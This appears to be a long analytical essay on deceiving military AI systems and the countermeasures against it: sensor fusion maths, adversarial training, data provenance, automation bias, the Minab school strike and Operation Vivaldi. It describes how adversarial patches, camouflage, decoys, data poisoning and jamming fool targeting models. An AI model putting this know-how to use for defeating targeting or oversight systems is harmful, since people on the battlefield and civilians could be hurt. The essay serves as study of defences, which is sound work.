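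The Pentagon's AI office, which received GARD's tools, is also short of staff. Its responsible AI division had filled three of ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI strategy were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council meant to share lessons between the services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

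### Fielding quickly or testing first

Hegseth cut the test office because he thought it was slowing down the delivery of weapons. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that his memo called many of the office's functions redundant and said they affected the department's ability to field the best systems quickly. In November 2025 he argued more broadly: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That means accepting a higher chance that a purchase will disappoint so that soldiers spend less time fighting without something they need. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which CNAS quotes, similarly says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

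Statistics give this side some support. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1% of engagements, testers need 299 trials in a row without a failure. At two trials a day that takes five months, during which the enemy may have repainted its trucks, and a new version of the software may need another five months of trials. Field use also exposes systems to tricks that no tester thought of, such as the striped trucks in Ukraine.

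Supporters of testing weapons before fielding them argue that an untested weapon may not help the soldier at all. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that "Responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because testing shows users what a system can and cannot do. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) points to faults in the Patriot air-defence system. In 1991 a timing error stopped a battery from intercepting a missile that killed 28 American soldiers, and in 2003 Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Engineers could at least trace the rules in that software, which they cannot do with a trained network.

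Learning from field use works best when failures are visible. A drone that dives on an inflatable launcher leaves evidence of its mistake, but one that flies over a hidden launcher does not. Militaries therefore learn slowly from field experience about hiding, the kind of deception that most laboratory research concerns. Errors in the field can also do harm, such as a strike on the wrong building, and an enemy can study every system it shoots down.

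A red team can test a system before fielding in less than five months because it tries to find a failure instead of proving that none exists. If a trick works in 10% of attempts, trying it 22 times gives a 90% chance of seeing it work at least once. At two attempts a day, that takes 11 days. Thinking of the trick is harder than running the trials, so the quality of the red team matters more than the number of trials.

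Some proposals combine the two approaches. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers from the start of a programme, test repeatedly and keep collecting users' views. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations, accepted five in part and rejected one. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, likewise calls for quicker feedback from troops to industry and for red-teaming in battlefield conditions that were not part of a model's training. This approach is sensible for software whose errors a person can still correct, but harder to justify for a weapon that goes on to strike after losing its radio link, because its first visible failure may kill someone.

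### What outsiders cannot see

In 2026 the test office removed all its public reports from its website, including some that had been there for years. Reading them now requires a Defense Department access card, although the law requires the office to publish its annual reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities from the reports. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation, and critics suspect that the department wants less scrutiny while it asks for record spending.

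The official's reason is partly sound, since a list of failures would help an adaptive attacker. It is weaker for old reports, which any interested government could have copied long ago. The office could also publish how many AI systems it tested, how many passed and whether the attackers were free to adapt, without naming any flaws. Unless it does, outsiders cannot tell whether a system withstood a determined red team or was never attacked.

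It is also hard to know what the tests should cover. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it, although it is unclassified. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A system that initiates actions needs a harder test than one that only answers an analyst's questions.

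The Senate committee's bill would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Even with full reporting, it would undercount successful deceptions, because units can report only the ones they notice.

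## Countermeasures and their limits

An armed force that expects deception can combine several sensors, harden its models, guard its data, or have people check the software's recommendations before anyone acts on them. It can also train to fight without the software. Each of these measures lowers accuracy, takes time or requires staff, and none stops every kind of deception.

### Combining sensors

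Sensor fusion makes deception harder because a disguise that works on one sensor often fails on another. A printed patch that fools a camera has no effect on a radio receiver. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which each further report should raise a commander's confidence. When the reports are independent,

odds after the reports = odds before × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × ratio₃.

Each sensor's likelihood ratio is the chance that it reports a launcher when one is present, divided by the chance that it reports one when none is. Suppose a site starts with a 10% probability of holding a launcher, or odds of 1 to 9, and three sensors with ratios of 5 all report one. Multiplying the odds by all three ratios gives 125 to 9, a probability of 93%. If one decoy causes all three reports, they count as a single report, and the odds are 5 to 9, a probability of 36%.

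A sensor that finds nothing also changes the odds. Suppose each sensor reports a launcher at 75% of the sites that have one and 15% of those that don't, which gives the ratio of 5. A negative report then multiplies the odds by 0.25 ÷ 0.85, or 0.29. If the camera and the radar report a launcher but the radio receiver detects nothing, the probability is 45%. A launcher crew can therefore halve the searcher's confidence by keeping its radio off.

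Testing each sensor separately would not reveal how much decoys weaken the combination. Suppose decoys that fool all three sensors stand at one in ten of the sites without a launcher, and each sensor independently gives a false alarm at 5.6% of the rest. Each sensor's overall false-alarm rate at these sites is still 15% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.056), so its measured ratio is still 5. But all three sensors now give false alarms together at about 10% of these sites instead of 0.3%, and the combined ratio falls from 125 to about 4.

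Some systems settle disagreements between sensors by majority vote, which Zhang and colleagues considered too simple for real conditions. A vote gives a weak sensor as much influence as a strong one. Suppose the odds that a launcher is present start at 1 to 9, and a positive report from a very reliable radar multiplies them by 100. A camera and a radio receiver miss launchers so often that a negative report from either only halves the odds. If only the radar reports a launcher, the vote goes two to one against it, but Bayes' rule gives odds of 25 to 9 that a launcher is present, a probability of about 74%.

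The RAND team also suggested examining each image at several sizes with separate models, because a computed patch tends to work only at some sizes. If the models gave conflicting answers, a person would check the image. This would stop a crude patch, but it would require more computing and give people more images to check. It would be less effective against patterns trained at several sizes, such as Yan and colleagues' camouflage clothing.

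### The Uber crash and the value of track history

A majority vote among several models can fail because a sight that is unusual for one model may be unusual for the others too. In March 2018 an Uber test car with cameras, radar and lidar killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked her bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. According to the RAND team's analysis of the official investigation, the camera did not detect her until two seconds before the impact, and two of the three kinds of sensor failed to identify her correctly.

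The software also discarded what it had recorded of the pedestrian's movement. In the last 5.6 seconds it changed her label at least six times, and after each change it treated her as a new object. It assumed that anything labelled "other" was standing still. At a normal walking pace she would have moved nearly eight metres in those 5.6 seconds. If the changes came at even intervals, the software had only about one metre of movement under each label, too little to predict that she would cross the car's path.

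Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and the investigators reported that this version would have prevented the collision. Zhang and colleagues recommended a similar design for military systems. The software would maintain a model of each nearby object and try to match every new detection to an existing object, whatever its current label. If the classifier labeled a painted truck as a truck, then a bus, then "other", the software would still track it as one moving object.

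Nobody was trying to deceive the car, and the RAND team inferred from the timeline that its software relied on one sensor at a time instead of fusing their data. The crash is therefore stronger evidence against poor sensor fusion than against fusion in general. A filter that relies on an object's track history can also follow a false position that drifts slowly, as ship trackers may do under gradual spoofing.

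### Training against attacks

Adversarial training puts attacked pictures into the training data with their correct labels. In its standard form, engineers look for the model *f* that solves

minimise over *f* the average of [ maximum over δ of *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

Adversarial training finds the most damaging small change to each picture, then adjusts the model to withstand it. Finding that change takes several steps of calculation, and with seven steps per picture, training needs about eight times as much computing as usual.

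In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT tested adversarial training on the same collection of tiny photographs that RAND used. A model trained in the ordinary way labelled 95% of unaltered pictures correctly, but only 4% under a strong attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 46% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to 87%. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% under attack, though ordinary classifiers by then labelled nearly every unaltered picture correctly.

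Whether hardening a model is worthwhile depends on how often the enemy attacks. With Madry's figures, the hardened model gives more correct answers overall only if the enemy has altered more than about 16% of the pictures. But this calculation treats all errors as equal, and an enemy would save its best patterns for its most valuable equipment. A force might reasonably accept more mistakes about ordinary trucks to catch one disguised launcher.

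Adversarial training protects a model only against the kind of change used in training. When Madry's team trained a model against the one-step attack alone, the model resisted that attack very well but failed completely against a many-step attack. Neither one-step nor many-step training prepares a model for branches laid over a vehicle or for an inflatable copy. Training on a wider range of appearances may reduce accuracy less, since the Dutch laboratory TNO improved detection of camouflaged vehicles without losing accuracy on bare ones.

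### Keeping the model secret

Secrecy gave the defender little protection in RAND's experiment, where attackers who knew nothing about the model did almost as much damage as those with a full copy. Zhang and colleagues still advised protecting the model's parameters and training data, because each missing piece forces the enemy to spend more, but they said the defender should weigh this benefit against the cost of secrecy.

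A stronger version of the idea hides how the software prepares its pictures. Shuffling each picture's pixels in a way that an attacker would struggle to copy made attacks much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model. But it also reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures by 20%, because this type of network recognises objects from patterns among neighbouring pixels, and shuffling destroys many of those patterns.

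Keeping a model secret does not protect it against decoys, which an enemy can use without knowing anything about the model. The secrecy also ends once the enemy recovers the software from a crashed drone.

### Tracing the data

Provenance checks record where each item of data came from, who labelled it and what has happened to it since. Software can compute a short fingerprint of each file and recompute it later to reveal tampering, because the fingerprint changes if anyone alters the file. If a model behaves strangely, engineers can use the records to find every example from a suspect contractor and retrain the model without those examples.

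Chinese forces have rules for how units collect, label and track data from start to finish, according to Defense One, which recommends similar protection for American systems. The rules also affect training scenarios, post-exercise reviews and performance scores. This gives officers a personal reason to keep good records, though it might also tempt them to hide bad ones. The article does not report whether the rules have caught any corrupted data.

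A digital fingerprint shows only that a file has not changed since someone recorded the fingerprint. If a trusted drone photographs an inflatable launcher, the image is authentic even though the launcher is a decoy. An insider can also enter false labels under a valid name. Much of the web text used to train commercial language models has no provenance records.

Genuine data can become false with age. If 1% of the sites on a target list changed use each year, nearly 10% of the records left unreviewed for a decade would be wrong. A provenance check can show how old a record is, but somebody still has to act on that information.

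### How long an update takes

Retraining can defeat a known trick, but only after somebody notices it. Zhang and colleagues drew a comparison with the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radio and radar. The advantage went to the side that was quicker to recognise that a device had stopped working, withdraw it and send out a replacement. The team estimated how long the equivalent steps would take for AI:

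| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Notice that the enemy is fooling the model | Highly variable, partly a matter of luck |
| Develop a software fix or new tactics | Days to weeks |
| Distribute the software | Hours |
| Train the people who use it | Weeks |

These 2022 figures are estimates, not measurements, and no newer figures from the war in Ukraine are public. RFE/RL reported a second paint pattern on Russian trucks within days of the first, so Russian crews can probably repaint their trucks faster than Ukraine can photograph enough of them to retrain its models.

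An invented example shows why noticing quickly matters most. Suppose the enemy changes its paint every 30 days, and the searcher needs 20 days to notice, 7 to retrain and 1 to distribute the update. Each new paint then works for 28 of the 30 days, or 93% of the time. Halving the retraining time reduces this to 82%, while halving the time to notice reduces it to 60%.

As the RAND team pointed out, analysts who review a false alarm gain a labelled example for retraining. To find missed trucks, however, they have to look through the pictures the software rejected. If the software rejects 100,000 pictures a day and 100 of them contain a missed truck, an analyst who checks 200 at random each day will find one every five days on average. Finding four trucks with the same paint would take about 20 days.

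The team also wrote that an attack works only once if the defender discovers it, because it is easy to train a model against specific examples. In later work, however, retraining barely weakened the infrared coat that Zhu and colleagues designed, and a slightly different ring attack beat the repaired Go program. A hurried update also leaves less time to check whether the new model has begun to mistake civilian vans for painted trucks.

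### Human review

People can catch errors that software misses, but having the software changes how they search for errors. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which some participants did a simulated flight task with a computer aid that was usually right, and others did it without one. Participants with the aid missed more of the events it failed to point out than those without it. They also followed the aid's wrong advice when it contradicted other instruments that were fully reliable.

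A reviewer who misses a hidden launcher because the software drew no box around it makes an error of omission, and one who approves a strike on a decoy because the software labelled it a launcher makes an error of commission. In a follow-up published in 2000, Skitka and her colleagues found that pairs of people made both errors as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not omission. The tasks were simulations with no lives at stake, so the exact rates may not carry over to a targeting cell. But the results give reason to doubt that requiring a second person to approve a strike doubles the protection.

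A high volume of targets makes careful review harder. The defence analyst Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, calculated that about 500 targets a day in the opening weeks of the war against Iran left just under three minutes for each. That assumes people reviewed the targets one at a time. Ten teams working in parallel around the clock would have nearly half an hour per target. But extra teams do not help at a step every target must pass through, such as approval by a single commander.

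Even good reviewers miss more errors as the list of proposed targets grows. If 2% of 1,000 targets are wrong and reviewers catch 90% of the errors, two wrong targets remain. If they rush and catch only half, ten remain. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official interviewed in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), said armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He thought leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

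### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, the two American Tomahawk missiles that hit the school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The article draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. Iranian state media put the toll at 182. The Americans' outdated records still listed the site as part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, an error that did not result from deception.

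The change was visible in satellite imagery. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base, and a 2018 image showed a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The analyst's note, which the targeting process missed, dated from 2019. The neglect may have had an ordinary cause. The compound belonged to the Guard's naval force, and according to The New York Times (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency had long focused more on Iran's missiles than on its navy.

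Commanders also had a more general warning in the targeting databases, which marked some Iranian records as outdated and in need of review, as Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* explains. Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets, and that his sources thought this contributed directly to the strike.

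People disagree about how much AI contributed to the school strike in Minab. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported in March that the fault lay with the people who had built the target lists over many years. Reviewers normally check targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if something looks odd, they can request software that compares old and new satellite images. It was unclear whether anyone had done so in this case. Albergotti argued that AI might have prevented the error, since even an internet search would have found the school.

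The officials who later spoke to the Los Angeles Times also blamed old data, but added that some staff at Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven. These staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not know why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence showed a fault in its software. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The two accounts are consistent if people created the false record and others then assumed the software would catch it.

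The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. The officials could not tell whether a review would have raised doubts about the school. In September a United Nations mission concluded that the failure to update and verify the data went beyond negligence and that the United States had acted recklessly, according to The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The Pentagon said that its investigation was continuing. In October officials planned to hold back their report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what the public knows about the inquiry therefore comes from anonymous officials.

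A deceiver could exploit the same weakness without forging anything. An enemy who knew that a target list was ten years old could move its headquarters out of the listed buildings, and the missiles would hit empty ones. Sensor fusion would not help if nobody pointed a sensor at the site.

Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. It can find a conflict between two records, but it will miss a forgery that agrees with all the other records. People may also come to rely on this function, as some relied on Maven before it was added.

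Secrecy slowed the military's efforts to learn from the strike. Cohen reported that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders who were still choosing targets could have used it. The military also had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike. A US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that review.

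### Practising disagreement

Chinese military writers want commanders to practise overruling their machines in simulations that include deception. Defense One reports that when *PLA Daily* proposed this, it warned that officers could become dependent on technology and amplify biases in the training data. Later commentary called for "cognitive consistency" between officer and tool, and described wargames in which the software models the enemy's behaviour and quickly develops courses of action.

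Skitka's follow-up suggests such training could make officers better at rejecting bad advice, but might not help them notice what the software has left out. Chinese instructors could test for this by hiding a real threat from the software as well as feeding it false ones. The articles describe a method but give no results, so they are weak evidence that Chinese officers are harder to deceive.

Letting an officer overrule the machine improves decisions only if the officer corrects more errors than they introduce. Suppose the machine gives good advice 90% of the time, and the officer corrects 60% of its errors but also replaces 10% of its good advice with worse choices. The final decision is then right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 87% of the time, slightly less than the 90% from following the machine every time. If every training scenario contains a deception, officers may learn to overrule too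 readily.

### Working without the system

The surest protection against a deceived system is being able to work without it. The regiment that plays the enemy at the National Training Center does this with its four layers of communication. Its commander, Colonel Kevin Black, told Breaking Defense that junior leaders at the front decide when to switch between them, without waiting for approval or for technicians to restore the network.

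This method takes a lot of practice. One of the regiment's captains had spent seven years in its mock battles, and the Army could not give every brigade that much practice. Infantry and tank officers often know little about how their radios can fail, and signals soldiers may not know how the radios fit into the battle plan. Companies that act on their own initiative without a shared aim can also end up attacking one at a time.

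Backup communications let units keep exchanging messages but don't ensure that the messages are genuine. An imitation of a commander's voice may be more convincing over a noisy radio because static hides its flaws. A unit can protect itself by asking for a code word that changes daily, which adds a few seconds to each order.

A safe default is what a system does when it loses its link or receives inputs it cannot reconcile. An attack drone might abandon its attack, for example, because missing a military truck usually matters less than hitting a civilian bus. The same rule would be dangerous for an air-defence battery, because holding fire could let a missile through. An enemy who knows the default can also exploit it. If jamming always makes the drones turn back, the enemy can protect a convoy with a jammer, without fooling the drones' cameras.

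### Ignoring true warnings

A military that fears deception may dismiss a true warning. In 1941 Stalin received many accurate reports of the coming German attack and discounted them, partly because he suspected Britain was trying to draw him into the war. A deceiver can encourage such doubt. Zhang and colleagues noted that a flood of false alarms might eventually force a defender to ignore its AI system, and the real targets would then need no disguise.

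Warnings about data can become less useful in the same way. If most records on a target list are flagged "out of date", the flag no longer helps a hurried officer decide which to check. The public accounts of the Minab strike do not give the share of Iranian records that were flagged.

How much doubt a force can tolerate depends on what it is about to do. Let *p* be the probability that a report is true, *F* the harm from acting on a false report and *M* the harm from ignoring a true one. Acting does less harm on average when

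*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

Suppose a headquarters receives a report that enemy guns have found it. If moving unnecessarily does 1 unit of harm and staying under fire does 20, the staff should move whenever the report has more than a 5% chance of being true, even if they strongly suspect a trick. For a missile strike near homes, acting on a false report might do nine times as much harm as letting a launcher escape, which puts the threshold at 90%. Three independent sensor reports would give a 93% chance that the launcher is real, just enough to strike. If one decoy could have caused all three reports, the chance would be only 36%, which is too low for a strike but high enough to justify sending a drone for a closer look.

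## Whether AI favours those who hide or those who search

Analysts disagree about whether AI helps armed forces more in searching for an enemy or in hiding from one. Some expect cheap sensors and fast software to make hiding impossible, while others expect AI to make deception more effective. Still others think the advantage will keep shifting between the two, or that control of the radio spectrum matters more than the quality of either side's AI.

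### Nowhere to hide

The argument that AI favours those who search begins with the signals a moving vehicle produces. The vehicle reflects light and radar waves, gives off heat and makes noise, and its crew usually has to use a radio. Camouflage can weaken some of these signals but cannot remove them all. The argument also assumes that an armed force can afford to watch the whole area, and that software can find the vehicle in the recordings before it has moved on. Cheap drones have made constant watching more plausible, and AI has made the analysis faster.

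Repeated looks make even a mediocre sensor effective. Suppose a truck takes 30 minutes to drive 15 kilometres to the front, and in each minute the enemy's drones have an independent 10% chance of noticing it. The truck's chance of arriving unseen is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Camouflage that halved the chance of detection per minute would raise that chance to only about 21%.

American officers predicted such transparency long before current AI. *Military Deception*, a 2019 War on the Rocks article by Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal, collects several examples and rejects the idea. Around the turn of the century, Admiral Bill Owens expected that commanders would soon see "everything of military significance in the combat zone". A later essay in Foreign Affairs predicted that there would be "nowhere to hide" once quantum sensors and other technologies were in service.

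Ukraine is the best evidence for the view that AI favours those who search. General Valery Zaluzhny, its former commander-in-chief, blamed "absolute transparency" for a zone of "absolute death" 10 to 15 kilometres deep along the front. Michael Posey and Chase Metcalf of the US Army War College quote him in *Deception on the Transparent Battlefield* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). Some analysts have concluded that armies can no longer manoeuvre large forces.

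Posey and Metcalf disagree, citing Ryan and Singer's point that "visibility is not the same as understanding". A drone can film a column of tanks but not the orders its commander has received. Before the ground attack of the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi observers noticed extra fuel convoys, bridging equipment and new tent camps west of Kuwait. Their leaders dismissed these as routine because they expected a direct attack on Kuwait, and two American-led corps then outflanked Iraqi forces through the western desert.

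Ukraine's invasion of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 is a better test, because Russia had far more drones and satellites than Iraq had. Only a handful of senior Ukrainian officers knew the plan. Units moved towards the border under the pretence of training or exchanging equipment, and false reports suggested that Ukraine could not attack before 2025. Ukraine also used air defences and electronic warfare to disrupt Russian reconnaissance and command. The attack surprised Russia, but it struck a weakly defended border, so it does not show that a large force could cross Zaluzhny's zone unseen.

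### Fog of war machines

Geist and Blumenthal argued that AI would help hiders more than searchers. They imagined "fog of war machines", software that plans deceptions automatically. Geist developed the idea in a later book on nuclear deterrence.

Their main premise is that the hider can record its own forces as often as it likes, while the searcher has to learn from noisy, incomplete and partly false data. The hider can also spoil the searcher's few genuine examples. If an army adds artificial quirks to its real radio traffic, software trained to separate real from fake has no clean sample to learn from.

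AI can then use that knowledge to make better fakes. The leading technique in 2019 was the generative adversarial network, in which one model produces fakes, another tries to detect them, and each improves by competing with the other. Geist and Blumenthal thought the technique could imitate the signatures of important targets and also create confusion. They reproduced a computer-generated picture that looks like a room at first glance but contains no recognisable object. An army might similarly arrange decoys, false signals and real equipment into a scene that confuses both software and analysts.

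They also expected weaknesses in the searcher's own software to help the deceiver. Programs that combine reports about many targets work fairly well in quiet conditions but degrade rapidly amid noise and clutter. These programs rely on approximations, which sometimes give wrong answers, and on assumptions that a deceiver can try to violate.

Hiders know less than this argument assumes. In a generative adversarial network, the model making the fakes learns from the detector's response to every attempt. An army can test a false signature on its own detector, but the enemy's may work differently, and in battle the army seldom learns why a fake failed. It must also build the fake. Software can generate a radar image of a launcher in seconds, but fooling a real radar requires placing a reflector or transmitter in a field.

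Geist and Blumenthal argued that deception has not dominated war, despite its advantages, because staffs planned it haphazardly and commanders were reluctant to divert troops and equipment to a plan that would be worse than useless if the enemy saw through it. Software could make the planning more systematic, but commanders would still have to give up the troops and equipment.

Geist and Blumenthal expected a "deception-dominant world" in which states could no longer judge who had the advantage, and so felt less secure. They did not predict that defenders would benefit. Better deception can help an attacker just as easily, and it does not protect a defender from the attacks that hit.

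### RAND on hiding and finding

Burdette, Geist and their co-authors at RAND reached a more cautious conclusion in January 2026 than Geist had in 2019. They wrote that AI *will* improve finding by quickly combining intelligence from many sensors, and that more sophisticated hiding *could* help offset this, but would require new methods and investment in deception. They expected the competition to remain contested. Because Geist worked on both studies, their partial agreement is not independent confirmation.

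According to ScienceBlog, the researchers argued that even if AI removed human brainpower as a bottleneck, a searcher would still lack information and face the basic limits of reasoning under uncertainty. A deception planner could exploit both by directing swarms of decoys, moving troops while no satellite was overhead, and generating false radio traffic. It could also deliberately reveal some real units to add to the confusion.

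Decoys could protect launchers even from a searcher with perfect analysis, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10 launchers and 240 decoys stand at 250 sites and look identical from a distance. The searcher has five drones, each of which needs 15 minutes to check a site, so together they check 20 sites an hour. If every launcher moves once an hour, each has only an 8% chance of being checked before it moves. Without the decoys, the same drones could check all 10 launchers in half an hour.

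The searcher could check all 250 sites within the hour by buying 58 more drones, for a total of 63. If the decoys cost $10,000 each, the hider has spent $2.4 million, so the searcher would spend less than the hider only if each extra drone and its crew cost less than about $41,000. The outcome depends on these prices, which AI may lower for both sides.

The RAND team's other reason for expecting hiding to survive is that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case exactly in a practical time. Ten objects recorded in five successive radar scans can be linked into tracks in about 10²⁶ ways. However, a searcher doesn't need a perfect answer, and approximate methods often find a good one when the objects are well separated. The hider also faces this limit, because choosing the best arrangement of decoys and movements is usually a hard problem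 too. Missing information is a better reason to expect hiding to survive.

Burdette and his colleagues called their work a conceptual framework and a preliminary assessment. They recommended research and experiments on AI tools for deception, and advised the United States to plan for opponents who adapt rather than count on a lasting lead in AI.

### Find and fool

Layton's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* (2021), a paper for the Australian Defence College, treats searching and deceiving as two uses of the same technology. It argues that AI's main value in combat in the short to medium term is to "find and fool". Machine learning finds objects in cluttered data faster and better than people, but it lacks robustness, so an opponent can fool it. Layton therefore argues that an armed force should use AI to search while deceiving the enemy's AI.

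A detector can beat people on ordinary images and still fail on unusual ones. Layton described this weakness in narrow AI systems. The general models that followed are harder to confuse, but camouflage still cut the score of TNO's broadly trained detector by about 30 points in 2026.

Every army both hides and searches, so his argument doesn't predict whether hiders or searchers will win. If he is right, an army that invests only in sensors will probably be easier to deceive than one that also practises deception. According to Defense One, Chinese troops already practise both fooling opposing AI and spotting when their own machines are wrong.

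### Faster learning

Another view is that neither side can keep an advantage, because searchers retrain to see through new disguises and hiders find the weaknesses of new detectors. Ryan and Singer list faster and better-integrated adaptation among the trends that will shape deception. If they are right, an army should care less about how good its current system is than about how quickly it notices a failure and sends out a replacement. The change from zebra stripes to swirls on Russian trucks fits this pattern, though nobody has shown that retraining caused it.

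This claim is mainly about organisation, and it holds best for tricks that leave some evidence in the data. To detect a perfect decoy, the searcher needs another kind of sensor, which may take years to develop and buy.

Deceptions that exploit a commander's expectations seem to stay effective much longer than those that exploit a classifier. Magruder reinforced what McClellan already believed in the 1860s, the Allies did the same to Hitler in 1944, and Ukraine did it to Russia in 2024. Armies have studied this method for generations without becoming immune to it. The side that learns faster may therefore win the contest between camouflage and recognition software but still be deceived through its commanders' expectations.

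### Control of the spectrum

In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, an Atlantic Council report, Kunertova (2026) doubted that AI creates new kinds of vulnerability. Opponents can corrupt its data, steal its models or damage its computers, but armed forces already face similar threats to other software. She thought they could manage these threats with good cyber security and reliable power supplies. The consequences of an attack become more serious once a force depends on AI to see and decide.

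Her second premise is that modern forces rely on sensors, satellites and data links, all of which an enemy can jam, blind or spoof. She concludes that victory requires "electromagnetic spectrum dominance". An army that controls the spectrum can keep its own AI supplied with data and cut off the enemy's, whichever side has the better model.

The report draws on interviews, scenarios and a closed workshop in Washington, so its rankings are expert opinion. The experts' list of likely attacks began with blinding the sensors on reconnaissance platforms and included confusing algorithms with data that fit no pattern, cutting undersea cables and spying on suppliers' laboratories. They considered people the most vulnerable part of an AI system and computing power the least. That ranking is somewhat at odds with the conclusion about the spectrum, since jamming equipment does not protect an officer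 from automation bias.

The claim that nothing is new in kind depends on how broadly one defines the kinds. Ordinary security measures would not stop a painted pattern or a decoy, because the attacker never enters the network. Kunertova includes tampering with a drone's surroundings among the threats, but it is hard to see how cyber security would manage it. An engineer can often fix a software fault by correcting a few lines, but KataGo still lost to new ring attacks after its developer retrained it.

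Autonomy weakens the conclusion about the spectrum. Kunertova acknowledges that jamming has little effect on vehicles that navigate and attack without radio links. Daniels advises the US military to assume that most future operations will have poor connectivity or none. If he is right, both sides may fail to dominate the spectrum, and how well a drone's onboard model is trained could matter more than jamming.

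The experts at Kunertova's workshop did not think that using AI in itself makes an attack more escalatory. They expected governments to base their response on the target, the damage and the casualties. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that attacks on AI systems themselves could undermine stability between rival powers. Both works describe the difficulty of establishing who caused a failure as a danger.

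### Operation Vivaldi

In 2026 Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps pushed back Russian forces around Lyman, in the north of Donetsk region. The corps announced the offensive, Operation Vivaldi, on 15 September, though the fighting had begun by late spring. Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps took the lessons of the failed 2023 counteroffensive* that the troops advanced about a kilometre at a time under drone and air cover, and in five months reversed 18 months of Russian gains towards Sloviansk.

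The corps credited deception with much of its success. Its commander, Andrii Biletskyi, said the Russians had expected the main attack to follow a line from the village of Shandryholove to Zelena Dolyna. They used up their reserves in counterattacks there and "slept through the main strike", which captured Nove, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's Operation Vivaldi liberates 3 more settlements, inflicts 2,000 Russian losses* (2026). According to the corps' own account, reported by War on the Rocks, a special unit used fake signatures and false stories to create a misleading picture of the battlefield.

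Outside analysts have confirmed the result more fully than the explanation for it. The Czech report *Vzdávali se po celých skupinách, i s důstojníky a dronovými piloty* (Centrum.cz, 2026) notes that the American research project Critical Threats confirmed the territorial gains, but that nobody has independently confirmed the Russian losses. The Institute for the Study of War called the disruption of Russia's attempted encirclement "operationally significant", according to London Business News' *Ukraine’s Vivaldi offensive punches through Russian lines* (2026). The corps' total of 176 square kilometres includes 75 that it cleared of Russian infiltrators, so the area it recaptured was closer to 100.

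The supposed feint began with a real victory. On 20 September the corps announced that it had taken Shandryholove, which Biletskyi called critical for both sides, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine reveals new Operation Vivaldi gains in Donetsk Oblast* (2026). The Ukrainians may have used that success to make a further attack in the same direction believable. Or they may have attacked in both directions and called one a feint afterwards. Russian orders showing why the reserves moved would help settle this, but none are public.

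Russia's own false reports may have contributed to the surprise. On 1 September President Putin claimed that Russia had captured Sviatohirsk, and six days later Biletskyi filmed himself walking around the town. A Russian military commentator warned that such claims lead neighbouring units to plan around the wrong front line and make it harder to request strikes on places Russia officially holds.

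Much of the operation's effect came from strikes and jamming, which did not depend on deceiving Russian forces. Drone units flew 36,000 strike missions in the first phase alone, against fuel depots, command posts, communications and river crossings. Other strikes hit Russian jammers and drone crews. The deputy commander, Maksym Zhorin, said that Ukrainian jammers and direction finders had helped suppress about 20,000 Russian drones. The corps also reported that Russia had withdrawn parts of Rubicon, its elite drone force, after heavy losses.

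Removing drones from the sky greatly improves the chance of moving unseen. In the earlier truck example, cutting the chance of detection from 10% a minute to 1% raises the truck's chance of arriving unseen from 4% to 74%. Losing its drones would also have made it harder for Russia to check whether the attack at Shandryholove was the main one. The feint best explains where the Russian reserves went, if Biletskyi's account is true. Strikes and jamming better explain why isolated units ran out of supplies and surrendered in groups.

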